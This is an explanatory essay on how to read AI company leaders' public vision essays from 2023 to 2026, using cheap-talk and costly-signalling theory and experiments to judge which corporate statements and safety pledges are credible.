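# AI Executives' Public Vision Essays: Costly Signals or Cheap Talk?

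## What are AI executives' vision essays, and why is it hard to know how to read them?

A vision essay is a long public text, signed by the leader of a company, about where artificial intelligence (AI) is going and what part the company will play in it. Between February 2023 and August 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Microsoft's AI division each signed at least one text of this kind. The texts range from a page or two to 20,000 words. By late July 2026, several were coming out within the same two weeks, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* treated them as rival blueprints meant to sway Washington while the Trump administration worked out how to review the most capable models.

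People read these essays for clues to what AI companies will do. It is hard to tell how reliable the clues are, because the executives who know a company's plans best also gain when readers believe their account of them.

### The texts, from 2023 to 2026

The series starts with *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Sam Altman published on OpenAI's website on 24 February 2023. Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and by AGI (artificial general intelligence) he meant AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He argued for a gradual transition, in which the company releases increasingly powerful systems so that society has time to adjust. He also said that OpenAI would treat the risks of AGI seriously and "operate as if these risks are existential".

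Three texts followed in 2024. In July Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook's owner, Meta, argued for open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download, run and change. He expected AI to develop much as open-source software had, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. On 23 September Altman published *The Intelligence Age* (2024), a blog post on the prosperity that AI could bring. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*, picked out its boldest line, a guess at when superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) might arrive. In October Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published *Machines of Loving Grace*. In it he described what could go right in the five to ten years after powerful AI appears, from biology to the fight against poverty, and explained why he usually talked about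 risks instead.

The 2025 texts are shorter and more confident about timing. On 10 June, Altman announced in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started" and proposed first solving alignment (getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term), then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. On 30 July, Zuckerberg published Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter promising everyone an AI that helps with their own goals. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), published on 6 November, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, rejected the idea of a race to AGI and proposed powerful but limited systems that each work in one domain, such as medicine.

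On 26 January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay warning of bioweapons, AI that escapes human control, mass job losses and concentrated power. In June he proposed remedies in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asking for mandatory outside testing of the strongest models and for a government power to block their release.

Several of these texts appeared in July 2026. On the 14th Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which put AGI a few years away and proposed an American standards body that would test models before release and could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown. On the 24th Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, used his first post on X to share Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). This open letter,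 a borderline case because it is not a personal essay, urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Fortune (2026) counted 25 companies among its signatories, and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang's first-ever post on X is in defense of open access* named Google, OpenAI and Meta among its backers. On the 27th Amodei responded to the same debate by calling for testing and for tighter controls on chips. On the 28th Zuckerberg (2026) published *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, a Wall Street Journal op-ed. On 10 August he published a version of about 6,500 words, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which says that safety comes from a balance of power among many people who all have superintelligence. Essays that argued for slowing AI development followed in the autumn.

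### Seven audiences for one text

Each of these texts reaches investors, potential recruits, the company's own staff, regulators, rivals, customers and the general public at once. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter, for example, came out ahead of Meta's second-quarter earnings report, as TechSpot noted, when investors would be looking at the company's spending on AI. Meta was also in the middle of a hiring drive. Fortune (2025) listed a $14.3 billion deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and hundreds of millions of dollars in offers to researchers at other laboratories, then asked whether even the best-paid researchers might need a more inspiring mission than AI in smart glasses. Suleyman recruited more openly, ending his essay with an invitation to join his team and a link to the vacancies.

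Staff matter as readers because they have their own views and can object or leave. More than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a petition on 28 July 2026 asking Washington to build tools for slowing development, according to Axios. Amodei thanked many of his staff for comments on drafts of the June essay. As for regulators, Hassabis told Axios that he had discussed his plan with the administration before publishing it (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026), and Amodei released draft legislation with his essay.

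Rivals also read the essays and sometimes praise them. Peers, in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, named Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who praised the Hassabis plan. Zuckerberg used his August essay to attack competitors, writing that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments rather than individuals. Customers are a less obvious audience, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, observed that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic sell to large companies, because the work that guards against catastrophe also makes its models more reliable. Meta plainly wanted the general public to read the August essay, which it published in eight languages, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

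The same sentence can mean different things to several of these audiences. If an essay claims that superintelligence is near and dangerous, an investor may take that as news of an enormous market, a recruit as a reason to join, a regulator as a request for rules, and a corporate customer as a sign of a careful supplier. An outsider can't tell from the wording alone which of them the author had in mind.

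### What the writer knows and the reader does not

Executives know things about their models that their readers cannot check. Axios reported that Altman's main topic in White House meetings was the ability of Astra, a model family that OpenAI had not yet released. Officials got a preview that ordinary readers did not get. This inside knowledge is also a good reason to read the essays. Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year*, called *The Gentle Singularity* typical Altman hype but added that Altman's essays often contain hints of what OpenAI will do next. The forecast in Zeff's title held up. Altman expected systems capable of new insights in 2026, and in the summer of that year OpenAI credited an internal version of Astra with advances on ten major open problems in mathematics.

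Readers can eventually check a forecast like that one against events, but events reveal much less about what a company intends, and intentions are where the writer's knowledge most exceeds the reader's. Zuckerberg's record on open source shows the difficulty. In 2024 he argued for it as a matter of principle. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", which Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took as a sign of possible retreat. In his August 2026 essay he championed openness again, and Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, the same day. In 2024, as the Columbia Journalism Review reported, analysts had pointed out that Meta owns no cloud-computing business and so gains from open models that other companies' clouds can host. Someone reading only the 2024 text could not have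 told whether Zuckerberg was arguing from conviction or taking a position that suited Meta at the time.

In economics, a signal is something a better-informed party says or does that may change what others believe about it. The hidden trait that the signal is about is called the party's type. For an AI company, the type that matters most is how willing it is to give up profit or speed for safety. Outsiders cannot observe this directly, and every company would like to be seen as willing.

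A product warranty shows how some signals work and others fail. Suppose that two firms sell washing machines that look the same in the shop. Of the first firm's machines, 2 in 100 break down within five years; of the second firm's, 40 in 100. Each firm knows its own figure and the shopper knows neither. Both can print "built to last" on the box, at no cost worth mentioning, so both do, and the shopper learns nothing from it. The slogan is cheap talk: a message that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked when it is sent. (Cheap talk need not be false. The first firm's slogan is true, but the shopper cannot tell it from the other one.)

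Now suppose both firms can offer five years of free repairs, and each repair costs them $200. The promise costs the first firm about $4 a machine on average and the second about $80. If buyers will pay $30 more for a machine with a warranty, only the first firm gains by offering one. The warranty is a costly signal, a statement or act that would cost an insincere sender more than a sincere one. It helps the shopper tell the firms apart because it costs them different amounts, provided a court will make the firm honour its promise. A gold-plated box would not help, however expensive, because it would cost both firms the same.

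Most of the content of a vision essay looks more like cheap talk than a costly signal. A company that cared nothing for safety could publish the same paragraphs about benefiting humanity with little more than its leader's time. Possible exceptions include specific promises and sums of money. Amodei wrote that Anthropic intended to put "substantial financial backing" behind the proposals that came with his June 2026 essay, and he used the economists' term when he called them "first steps to signal our seriousness". He did not address whether they would have cost a less serious company more. There is also a body of theory on when cheap talk can be informative.

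### Marketing or candour

Sceptics read the essays as advertising, and they have good evidence. In case after case, the leader's theory of safety fits what the company sells. Amodei, whose business customers pay for controllable models, asks for control. Zuckerberg, whose products reach billions of consumers, wants every consumer to have superintelligence. Huang, who sells chips, supports open models, which give more people a reason to buy them. The regulation these leaders propose can also suit their companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found Amodei, Altman and Hassabis asking for broadly similar rules, and noted that their companies already have the lawyers and security teams to comply, while start-ups do not. The essays' omissions also support the sceptics. PPC Land counted the phrase "balance of power" 23 times in Zuckerberg's August essay and the word "advertising" not once, though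 advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes a digital-rights advocate, Matt Lane, who agreed with Zuckerberg that open source is important but thought that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

A harsher version of this view goes back to the first essay. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping while it promises to do an excellent job on climate change later. "Are they maybe just lying?" it asked. It then raised the possibility, which is harder to dismiss, that such people are trying to be honest but their bottom line will always incline them to think the time for sacrifice has not yet come.

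The case for trusting these essays starts with passages that no ordinary marketing department would want. Suleyman wrote that nobody he had met, inside or outside the laboratories, had "a reassuring answer" to how superintelligence could be made safe. Hassabis, whose company is one of the leaders in the race, complained that the field was not giving itself the time to get the next step right. Amodei has made the unpopular prediction that AI will remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In 2024 he conceded that AI companies praising their own technology "can come off like propagandists", and in 2026 he rejected the industry's talk of "better marketing", arguing that the public worries because the risks are real. In an Axios interview, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), Huang defended Chinese open models, which put him at odds with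 OpenAI and Anthropic, both Nvidia customers. Barbara Kellerman, who writes on leadership, reasoned in *AI – Who Must Lead?* that since Hassabis is clearly worried, everyone else should be too.

That conclusion is hasty, because warning that a product might overturn the labour market also advertises how powerful it is. But the sceptics' favourite evidence, that executives' beliefs suit their businesses, has a similar weakness, since people tend to build companies around what they already believe. Kahn pointed out that Amodei had been warning of catastrophic risks for years before his January 2026 essay. If he meant every word, we would still expect his company to have a safety-minded brand.

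Several careful readers have therefore declined to choose between reading the essays as sincere and reading them as promotion. Kahn called the January essay "a novella-length marketing message" but denied that this made Amodei insincere. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* took Altman's 2025 essay as a serious piece "meant to inform and also persuade". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts, then objected that the essay tried to convince people that everything would be fine. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* held that Zuckerberg might be both making a real bid to spread the technology and rebranding an advertising business.

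They are probably right that the motives are mixed, but that doesn't make the essays easier to interpret. A sincere chief executive and a calculating one at the same company could have published nearly the same essay. To tell them apart, a reader has to find something in or around the essay that the calculating one would have been unwilling to write.

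## Can a statement that costs nothing to make still carry information?

It can, if lying would leave the speaker worse off. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, and a firm with two openings. One job requires high ability. The other suits someone of low ability, because an able person would get bored and do it badly. Only Sally knows how able she is. Suppose she would be bored in the easy job if she is able, and overwhelmed in the hard one if she is not. Either way, she wants the firm to know the truth, so she tells it and the firm believes her.

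If the hard job instead paid much better, Sally would want it whatever her ability. She would say "my ability is high" either way, and the firm would learn nothing from it. Making the statement does not itself hurt her in either version of the story, but lying would hurt her only in the first.

Most speakers share some of the listener's interests but not others. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such a speaker can credibly say.

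### How bias limits what a speaker can say

In their model, a sender knows a fact, called the state, and sends a receiver a free message about it that nobody can check. The receiver reads the message and acts. The sender wants the action to be higher than the receiver does by an amount b, called the bias, which both of them know.

Suppose the state is the safety of a new AI model on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator decides how freely the company may release the model and wants the freedom to match the safety, so a model with a safety of 0.50 should get a freedom of 0.50. The company would want 0.58 for that model, which makes b equal to 0.08. It doesn't want unlimited freedom, because a disaster would hurt the company too. Each side loses the square of the distance between the freedom granted and its own ideal.

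Exact claims fail in this setting. If the regulator took numbers at face value, a company at 0.50 would report 0.58. If the regulator learned to subtract 0.08, the company would report 0.66. The company can offset any correction the regulator makes. But as Farrell and Rabin point out, talk doesn't have to be precise to mean something.

Suppose instead that the company only ever says "unsafe", "doubtful" or "safe". The regulator takes "unsafe" to mean below 0.013, "doubtful" to mean between 0.013 and 0.347, and "safe" to mean anything higher. It then grants freedom equal to the midpoint of that range, which is 0.007, 0.18 or 0.673. A company at 0.30 would like a freedom of 0.38. If it truthfully says "doubtful", it gets 0.18, which is 0.20 too low. If it says "safe", it gets 0.673, which is 0.29 too high. So it tells the truth, because exaggerating would leave it further from the freedom it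 wants.

The cut-offs follow from one condition. A company exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between them, or companies near the boundary would switch. With squared losses, indifference means that the company's ideal lies halfway between the two responses. Write tᵢ for the boundary at the top of range i. Then:

tᵢ + b = ½ · [ (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

Rearranging gives tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b, so each range is longer than the one below it by 4b. The ranges must also fill the scale from 0 to 1 exactly. With N ranges, that puts the cut-offs at:

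tᵢ = i/N + 2b·i(i − N)

For b = 0.08 and N = 3, the formula puts the boundaries at 0.013 and 0.347. A fourth range won't fit, because the lowest range would need a negative length. The larger the bias, the fewer ranges the sender can use. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives a maximum of seven ranges at b = 0.01, four at 0.04 and two at 0.12. From b = 0.25 upwards, the only range is the whole scale, so the sender can convey nothing.

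The ranges also widen in the direction of the bias. In the example, "safe" covers almost two thirds of the scale and "unsafe" just over one per cent. To a listener who understands the bias, a claim that suits the speaker is therefore vaguer than an admission that doesn't. This is a reason to give more weight to Suleyman's remark that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer on superintelligence than to a general assurance from the same essay. That reasoning holds only if the remark doesn't serve him in some other way, which it might for a company selling a safer alternative.

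The company's temptation to exaggerate hurts the company too. If the regulator ignored every message, its average squared loss would be 0.083. Messages that identify one of three ranges reduce this to 0.026, and learning the exact truth would reduce it to zero. The company's average loss is 0.0064 higher than the regulator's in each case, so the company would also do best if it could guarantee that its message was exactly true. Even a self-interested company therefore has a motive to give something up for credibility.

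Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that these partitions exist, and repaired the proof while leaving the theorem unchanged. Applying the model to essays is harder, because it assumes that the reader knows the writer's bias, b. Readers of Zuckerberg or Huang have to guess each man's bias from what his company sells.

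### When every company wants the same belief

The better-paid version of Sally's story has a counterpart among AI companies. Some companies are careful and some are careless, but all of them want to be trusted. In that case, statements about carefulness that cost nothing to make convey no information. If statement A earned more trust than statement B, any company making B would gain by switching to A, so no company would keep making B. All the statements companies make must therefore earn the same trust. Since trust must also be right on average, it stays at the level readers had before anyone spoke.

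Economists call this outcome babbling, because the message is no more informative than random noise. It is an extreme case of pooling, in which all types of sender send the same message. The opposite is separating, in which different types send different messages and so reveal which type they are.

AI companies are in this position whenever they describe their own character. Either type of company would gladly publish Altman's 2023 line about operating as if the risks were existential, so a reader who knew nothing else about OpenAI should have learned almost nothing from it about which type OpenAI is.

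Requests for regulation are different, at least in principle. If Amodei asks for mandatory testing and gets it, Anthropic has to comply with it. The tests would burden a careless company more, so it has less reason to ask for them. But the request is informative only if it has a real chance of success and the rules would hurt a careless company that asked for them. The largest laboratories are already equipped to comply, so a request from one of them is weaker evidence than it seems. The same reasoning applies to recruitment. A company that plans to release models quickly gains little from attracting staff who will object, so publishing a text that would appeal mainly to cautious researchers is some evidence that a company has no such plan.

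There is field evidence that statements that are free to make can distinguish between people who want different responses. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining interactions and argued that some sellers use round prices to show that they will accept less in order to sell sooner. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 per cent lower but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. Any seller can list a round price, but those who would rather wait for a better offer have a reason not to.

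Babbling is always a possible outcome, even where interests coincide. If the firm ignores Sally, she has no reason to speak truthfully, and if her words carry no information, the firm is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin regard this as absurd between people who share a language and an interest. In their view, listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Asking this about vision essays is better than dismissing them all as public relations, because the answer differs from sentence to sentence.

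Where the answer is the same for every type, something else has to separate the types, though a small difference may be enough. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) model two hostile groups and find that free reassurances carry no information, but that an arbitrarily small difference between types in the cost of sending them restores some.

### Speakers who will need to be believed again

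Executives publish more than one essay, and a company caught in a falsehood this year may find that nobody believes it next year. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) lists reputation and repeated interaction among the things that can make cheap talk credible, citing Sobel (1985). Suppose a company would gain 100 by breaking its word once, but would then lose 15 a year because people no longer trusted it. It keeps its word if it expects ten more years of dealings, because it would lose 150, but breaks it if it expects only five, because it would lose only 75.

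A good record is still weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that intends to exploit trust later has to build it up first. Suppose a reader initially thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful company always keeps its small promises, while a careless one keeps 80 per cent of them to look careful. After five kept promises, the reader should be about 75 per cent confident that the company is careful. If careless companies were patient enough to keep every small promise, the reader should still be at 50 per cent, and would learn which kind of company it was only when a promise became expensive to keep.

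Both problems are worse than usual for AI. Hassabis thinks AGI is a few years away, and an executive who believes the decisive period is that close might care less about being trusted in 2035. A company is also likely to be most tempted to release a model too early when it is the company's most capable one, so its record on easier decisions may not predict what it will do then. But a company that expects to need permission from governments during the decisive period has a strong reason to protect its reputation until then.

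A speaker can also be more reliable on some subjects than on others. Altman's accurate forecast about new insights in 2026 is a reason to take his next forecast more seriously, but not his next promise, because a careless company can forecast as well as a careful one.

### One text for audiences that want different things

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons used a model in 1989 to show that a public message to two audiences can be more believable than a private message to either. For example, the public message could be a chief executive's essay that investors and regulators both read. *Strategic Information Transmission*, a 2017 survey by Blume, Lai and Lim, describes the model.

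The executive knows whether the company's next model will be powerful or modest. Investors will put in more money if they believe the model is powerful, and a regulator will impose strict testing if it believes the same. The extra money is worth 2 to the company if the model is modest and 5 if it is powerful, because the company then needs more chips to serve its customers. Strict testing costs the company 3 in either case.

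An executive writing only to investors would always call the model "powerful", and one writing only to the regulator would always call it "modest", so neither reader should believe the claim. In a single public text, calling a powerful model "powerful" gains the executive 5 and loses 3, while calling a modest model "powerful" gains 2 and loses 3. The executive therefore does better by telling the truth in both cases. Each audience can believe the text because the other is also reading it, an effect that Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

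The example works only if the two pressures are similar in size. If testing cost the company less than 2, the executive would always say "powerful", and if it cost more than 5, always "modest". So an essay that talks up a company's technology is more believable when regulation would seriously hurt the company than when the company could easily absorb it. The essay also becomes less informative if the executive can reassure officials in a separate meeting, or can write a passage that investors read one way and regulators another.

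An extra audience can also prevent honest communication, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A company might willingly tell outside safety researchers about a flaw, since they could help fix it. If customers are reading too, the admission would reduce sales, so the company leaves it out. A public essay may well be less candid than an internal memo by the same executive for this reason.

An experiment by Marco Battaglini and Uliana Makarov, reported by Blume and colleagues, found these effects in real people. Subjects played 18 rounds in pairs and 20 rounds with one sender and two receivers, under varying payoffs. Adding a second receiver made senders more truthful in the games where the theory predicted it would, including games in which neither receiver alone could have got the truth. It also made communication break down in the games where the theory predicted subversion.

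Readers can also compare several speakers. In theory, a decision maker can learn more from two biased experts than from either alone, by relying on each where that expert's interests match the decision maker's own. A reader might, for example, trust Huang on what a ban on open models would do to small developers and Amodei on what such models could do in the wrong hands. Blume and colleagues describe experiments in which this worked when the shared interests were easy to see and failed when they were not. William Minozzi and Jonathan Woon ran an experiment closer to the situation of someone reading rival manifestos, in which the receivers did not know the two senders' biases. The receivers did well by averaging the two messages, but the senders exaggerated more as the rounds went on, and communication broke down.

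### What people do in the laboratory

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested the theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer drew a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender. The sender reported a number to the receiver, truthfully or not, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the secret number, while senders earned most if the action exceeded it by a known bias, which took four values between 0.5 and 4. No two students met more than once, so reputation could not affect their choices. The table shows how closely messages tracked the secret number and actions tracked messages, compared with the most informative outcome the theory allows. A correlation of 1 means perfect tracking, and 0 means no connection.

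| Bias | Number and message, theory | Number and message, actual | Message and action, theory | Message and action, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

The main prediction held, and senders with a larger bias conveyed less information. But except at the smallest bias, senders were more truthful than the theory predicts, and receivers believed them more. At a bias of 4, where the theory predicts that reports carry no information, the secret number averaged 3.25 when senders reported "5". Receivers who took that report literally would have guessed too high, but it still contained information they could use. Students who played 31 rounds showed no clear sign of learning to behave as the theory predicts.

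Earnings are a better measure of whether listening is worthwhile. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 would have averaged 71.6 points. At a bias of 2, receivers averaged 83.7, so they gained by listening. At a bias of 4, they averaged 65.8, while senders earned about 7 points more than in the babbling outcome. Receivers in that condition had good information, but they did worse than if they had ignored the messages because they didn't discount them enough.

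*Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) tested whether the students were truthful only because the experiment made them report a number. Some of its 74 subjects could write whatever they liked. The secret number now ran from −100 to 100, and in half of the rounds the bias was so large that babbling was the only equilibrium. Minozzi and Woon expected free text to reduce the excess honesty, but the correlation between the secret number and the receiver's action was 0.64 with free text and 0.47 with numbers alone, so prose seems to inform readers better than bare numbers do. In the high-bias rounds, however, most of the benefit went to senders. Free text was worth about $1.16 to them and 14 cents to receivers, and the receivers' gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

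I would not carry these numbers over to chief executives.

Students playing for small sums may find lying more uncomfortable than executives whose lawyers and communications staff review their drafts. The receivers also knew the exact size of the sender's bias, which readers of an essay don't. But executives write under their own names for people they will deal with again, which should make them more truthful than anonymous strangers.

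One explanation for the excess honesty is that people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Cai and Wang could classify about three quarters of their subjects this way. Some senders told the truth and some receivers believed what they were told, while others exploited the believers or allowed for the exploiters. Another explanation is that people dislike lying, and dislike big lies more than small ones. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani in which either this dislike or the presence of a few naive readers leads every sender to exaggerate. Experienced readers deflate the claims and recover the truth, while naive readers are deceived. Much of the hype about AI may work like this, with investors who have heard many such forecasts marking them down while newcomers take them literally.

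Vague wording deserves the same suspicion. In an experiment by Marta Serra-Garcia, Eric van Damme and Jan Potters, also in the survey by Blume and colleagues, a leader learned whether the value of a joint project was low, intermediate or high and then sent a message to a follower. When leaders could send only precise messages, they often lied about the intermediate value and called it high. When they could also send vague messages, they did that instead of lying. Since leaders were precise about high and low values, followers should have inferred from a vague message that the value was intermediate, but they did not.

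## What makes a statement costly enough to believe?

Michael Spence gave the standard answer in 1973, in a model of why employers pay more for graduates. Employers can't see how able an applicant is. Suppose a degree earns its holder an extra $100,000 over a career. Fees and effort cost an able student the equivalent of $60,000, but they cost a less able student $140,000 because he has to work much harder. Only the able student enrols, so employers can infer ability from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful.

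Now raise the cost by $50,000 for everyone. Neither student enrols, and employers learn nothing. Cut it by $60,000 instead and both enrol, so employers again learn nothing. The degree separates the two types only if:

cost to the able student < gain from being believed < cost to the less able student

The washing-machine warranty meets this condition, unlike the gold-plated box. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) points out that a signal can also work when it costs both types the same, provided they gain different amounts from it. For example, a $100 million gift to safety research costs a careless company as much as a careful one, but the careful company gets more for its money because it wanted the research done anyway. How much a reader can infer from the gift depends on that difference in benefit, which the size of the gift doesn't reveal.

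### Four ways to pay

The political scientist James Fearon applied Spence's ideas to international crises in 1997. A government that would really fight over territory wants its rival to know this, but a bluffing government can make the same threat. Fearon described two ways a government can make itself believed. It can sink costs by immediately taking a step whose expense it cannot recover, whatever it does next. Mobilising troops is the usual example. Or it can tie its hands by making a public promise or threat that would be damaging to go back on. Part of that damage is the audience cost, the loss of support or trust a speaker suffers for breaking a public promise.

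Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes sunk costs from tied hands by when the sender pays and whether the payment depends on what the sender does later. The sender pays sunk costs immediately, whatever it does afterward, while tied hands cost it something later, and only if it breaks its word. That leaves two combinations that Fearon had not named. Installment costs are paid later regardless of what the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs are paid immediately, but the sender recovers some of the money or effort by following through. For example, someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel is more believable if they have already packed, because the packing is wasted effort only if they stay.

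In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report from a think tank at Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET. Their examples cover governments as well as companies. For a company, the four might look like this:

- Tied hands: the company promises in public that outside testers will examine every new model before release. It pays a penalty only if it releases one without the tests.
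- Sunk cost: it builds an expensive facility for testing dangerous capabilities.
- Installment cost: it agrees to pay every year for a system that lets outsiders track how it uses its chips.
- Reducible cost: it spends heavily on making its models interpretable, so that researchers can work out why a model behaves as it does. The company recovers that money only if it goes on to do the safety checks that need interpretable models.

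Real cases are usually mixtures. A testing facility also helps a company make better products, which even a careless company would want, so only part of the facility's cost counts as a signal. The company can stop making the yearly payments, which weakens them as a signal. Quek observes that a sender may need to tie its hands to make a promise of future installments believable. CSET defines costly signals as those for which the sender loses something if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well but leaves out sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down.

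Quek also tested whether people find such signals convincing. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a territory. Each of them read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to "extremely costly", and then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
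|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds, a small cost was no more convincing than none at all. The slight dips in the middle column could be chance, as could the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 for installment costs. This may be because, as Fearon had suggested, a half-hearted signal makes people wonder why the sender didn't do more. If readers of vision essays reason the same way, an essay backed by a token sum for safety might earn a company no more trust than an essay without one.

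The absolute ratings deserve less weight. A threat with a cost of 0 is the same threat in all four rows, yet its rating ranges from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how Quek worded it. In every row except the last, that gap is larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10. The experiment also measured what people believe, which may not be justified. Only reducible costs raised ratings at every step, and participants had good reason to respond to them, since the country would recover its money by carrying out its threat.

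### A pledge and the chance of being caught

Most promises in vision essays would work, if at all, by tying hands. How well that works depends heavily on whether anyone would notice a broken promise.

Suppose a company can pledge not to release any model until outside testers have cleared it. Being believed is worth 10 units to the company. Keeping the pledge costs a careful company 4 units, because it would have done most of the testing anyway, and a careless company 25, because it would lose months of sales. If a company breaks the pledge, outsiders find out with probability q, and the company then pays a penalty of 20.

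The careless company will never keep the pledge, because keeping it would cost 25, more than the company could gain or lose in any other way. It therefore chooses between staying silent, which earns 0, and making a pledge it intends to break, which earns 10 − 20q on average. The careful company earns 10 − 4 = 6 by pledging and keeping its word.

| Chance of detection (q) | Expected penalty for breaking | Careful company | Careless company |
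|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | Pledges and breaks it (gains 8) | Pledges and breaks it (gains 8) |
| 0.3 | 6 | Pledges and keeps it (gains 6) | Pledges and breaks it (gains 4) |
| 0.6 | 12 | Pledges and keeps it (gains 6) | Stays silent (would lose 2) |

At q = 0.3 both companies publish the same pledge, so the types pool. At q = 0.6 only the careful company publishes it, so the types separate. The wording of the pledge, the cost of keeping it and the penalty are the same in both cases; only verification improves. Verification also affects whether the careful company keeps its pledge. Below q = 0.2, breaking the pledge costs less than keeping it, even for a company that can keep it fairly easily.

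A heavier penalty can make up for weak detection. At q = 0.3, the careless company would stay silent if the penalty were above 33. But if the penalty were below 10, even certain detection would not deter it, because being believed would be worth more than the penalty. Whether customers, staff and governments impose such penalties, and when courts do, are separate questions.

These figures assume that readers believe every pledge. Warier readers would discount a poorly policed pledge, which would deter some careless companies from making it. Suppose that half of all companies are careless and that a pledge's value rises in proportion to readers' confidence. At q = 0.3, the balance is reached when two thirds of careless companies make the pledge and readers are 60 per cent confident in any company that has made it. The pledge is then worth 6, which equals the expected penalty, so careless companies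 neither gain nor lose by making it. A weakly policed pledge should therefore raise a reader's confidence a little, in this case from 50 to 60 per cent, while at q = 0.6 it would make the reader certain.

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI, recommends raising q with neutral auditors, who can confirm a company's claims without publishing the evidence, and with rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company, serve the same purpose. Brundage expects this to be hard because the information that would prove a system safe may also reveal trade secrets or weaken security. Companies can also cheat, as Volkswagen did on emissions tests for cars, which are much simpler to check than AI systems. Nuclear arms control is an encouraging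 precedent, since rival governments found ways to inspect each other's weapons sites.

A harder problem is that the incentives to keep a promise may change before it is tested. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to crush them. They worry about a power shift, in which AI makes breaking a promise so advantageous that penalties that look large today no longer deter anyone. They also worry about a type shift, in which a government that was sincere when it promised changes its aims or its personnel.

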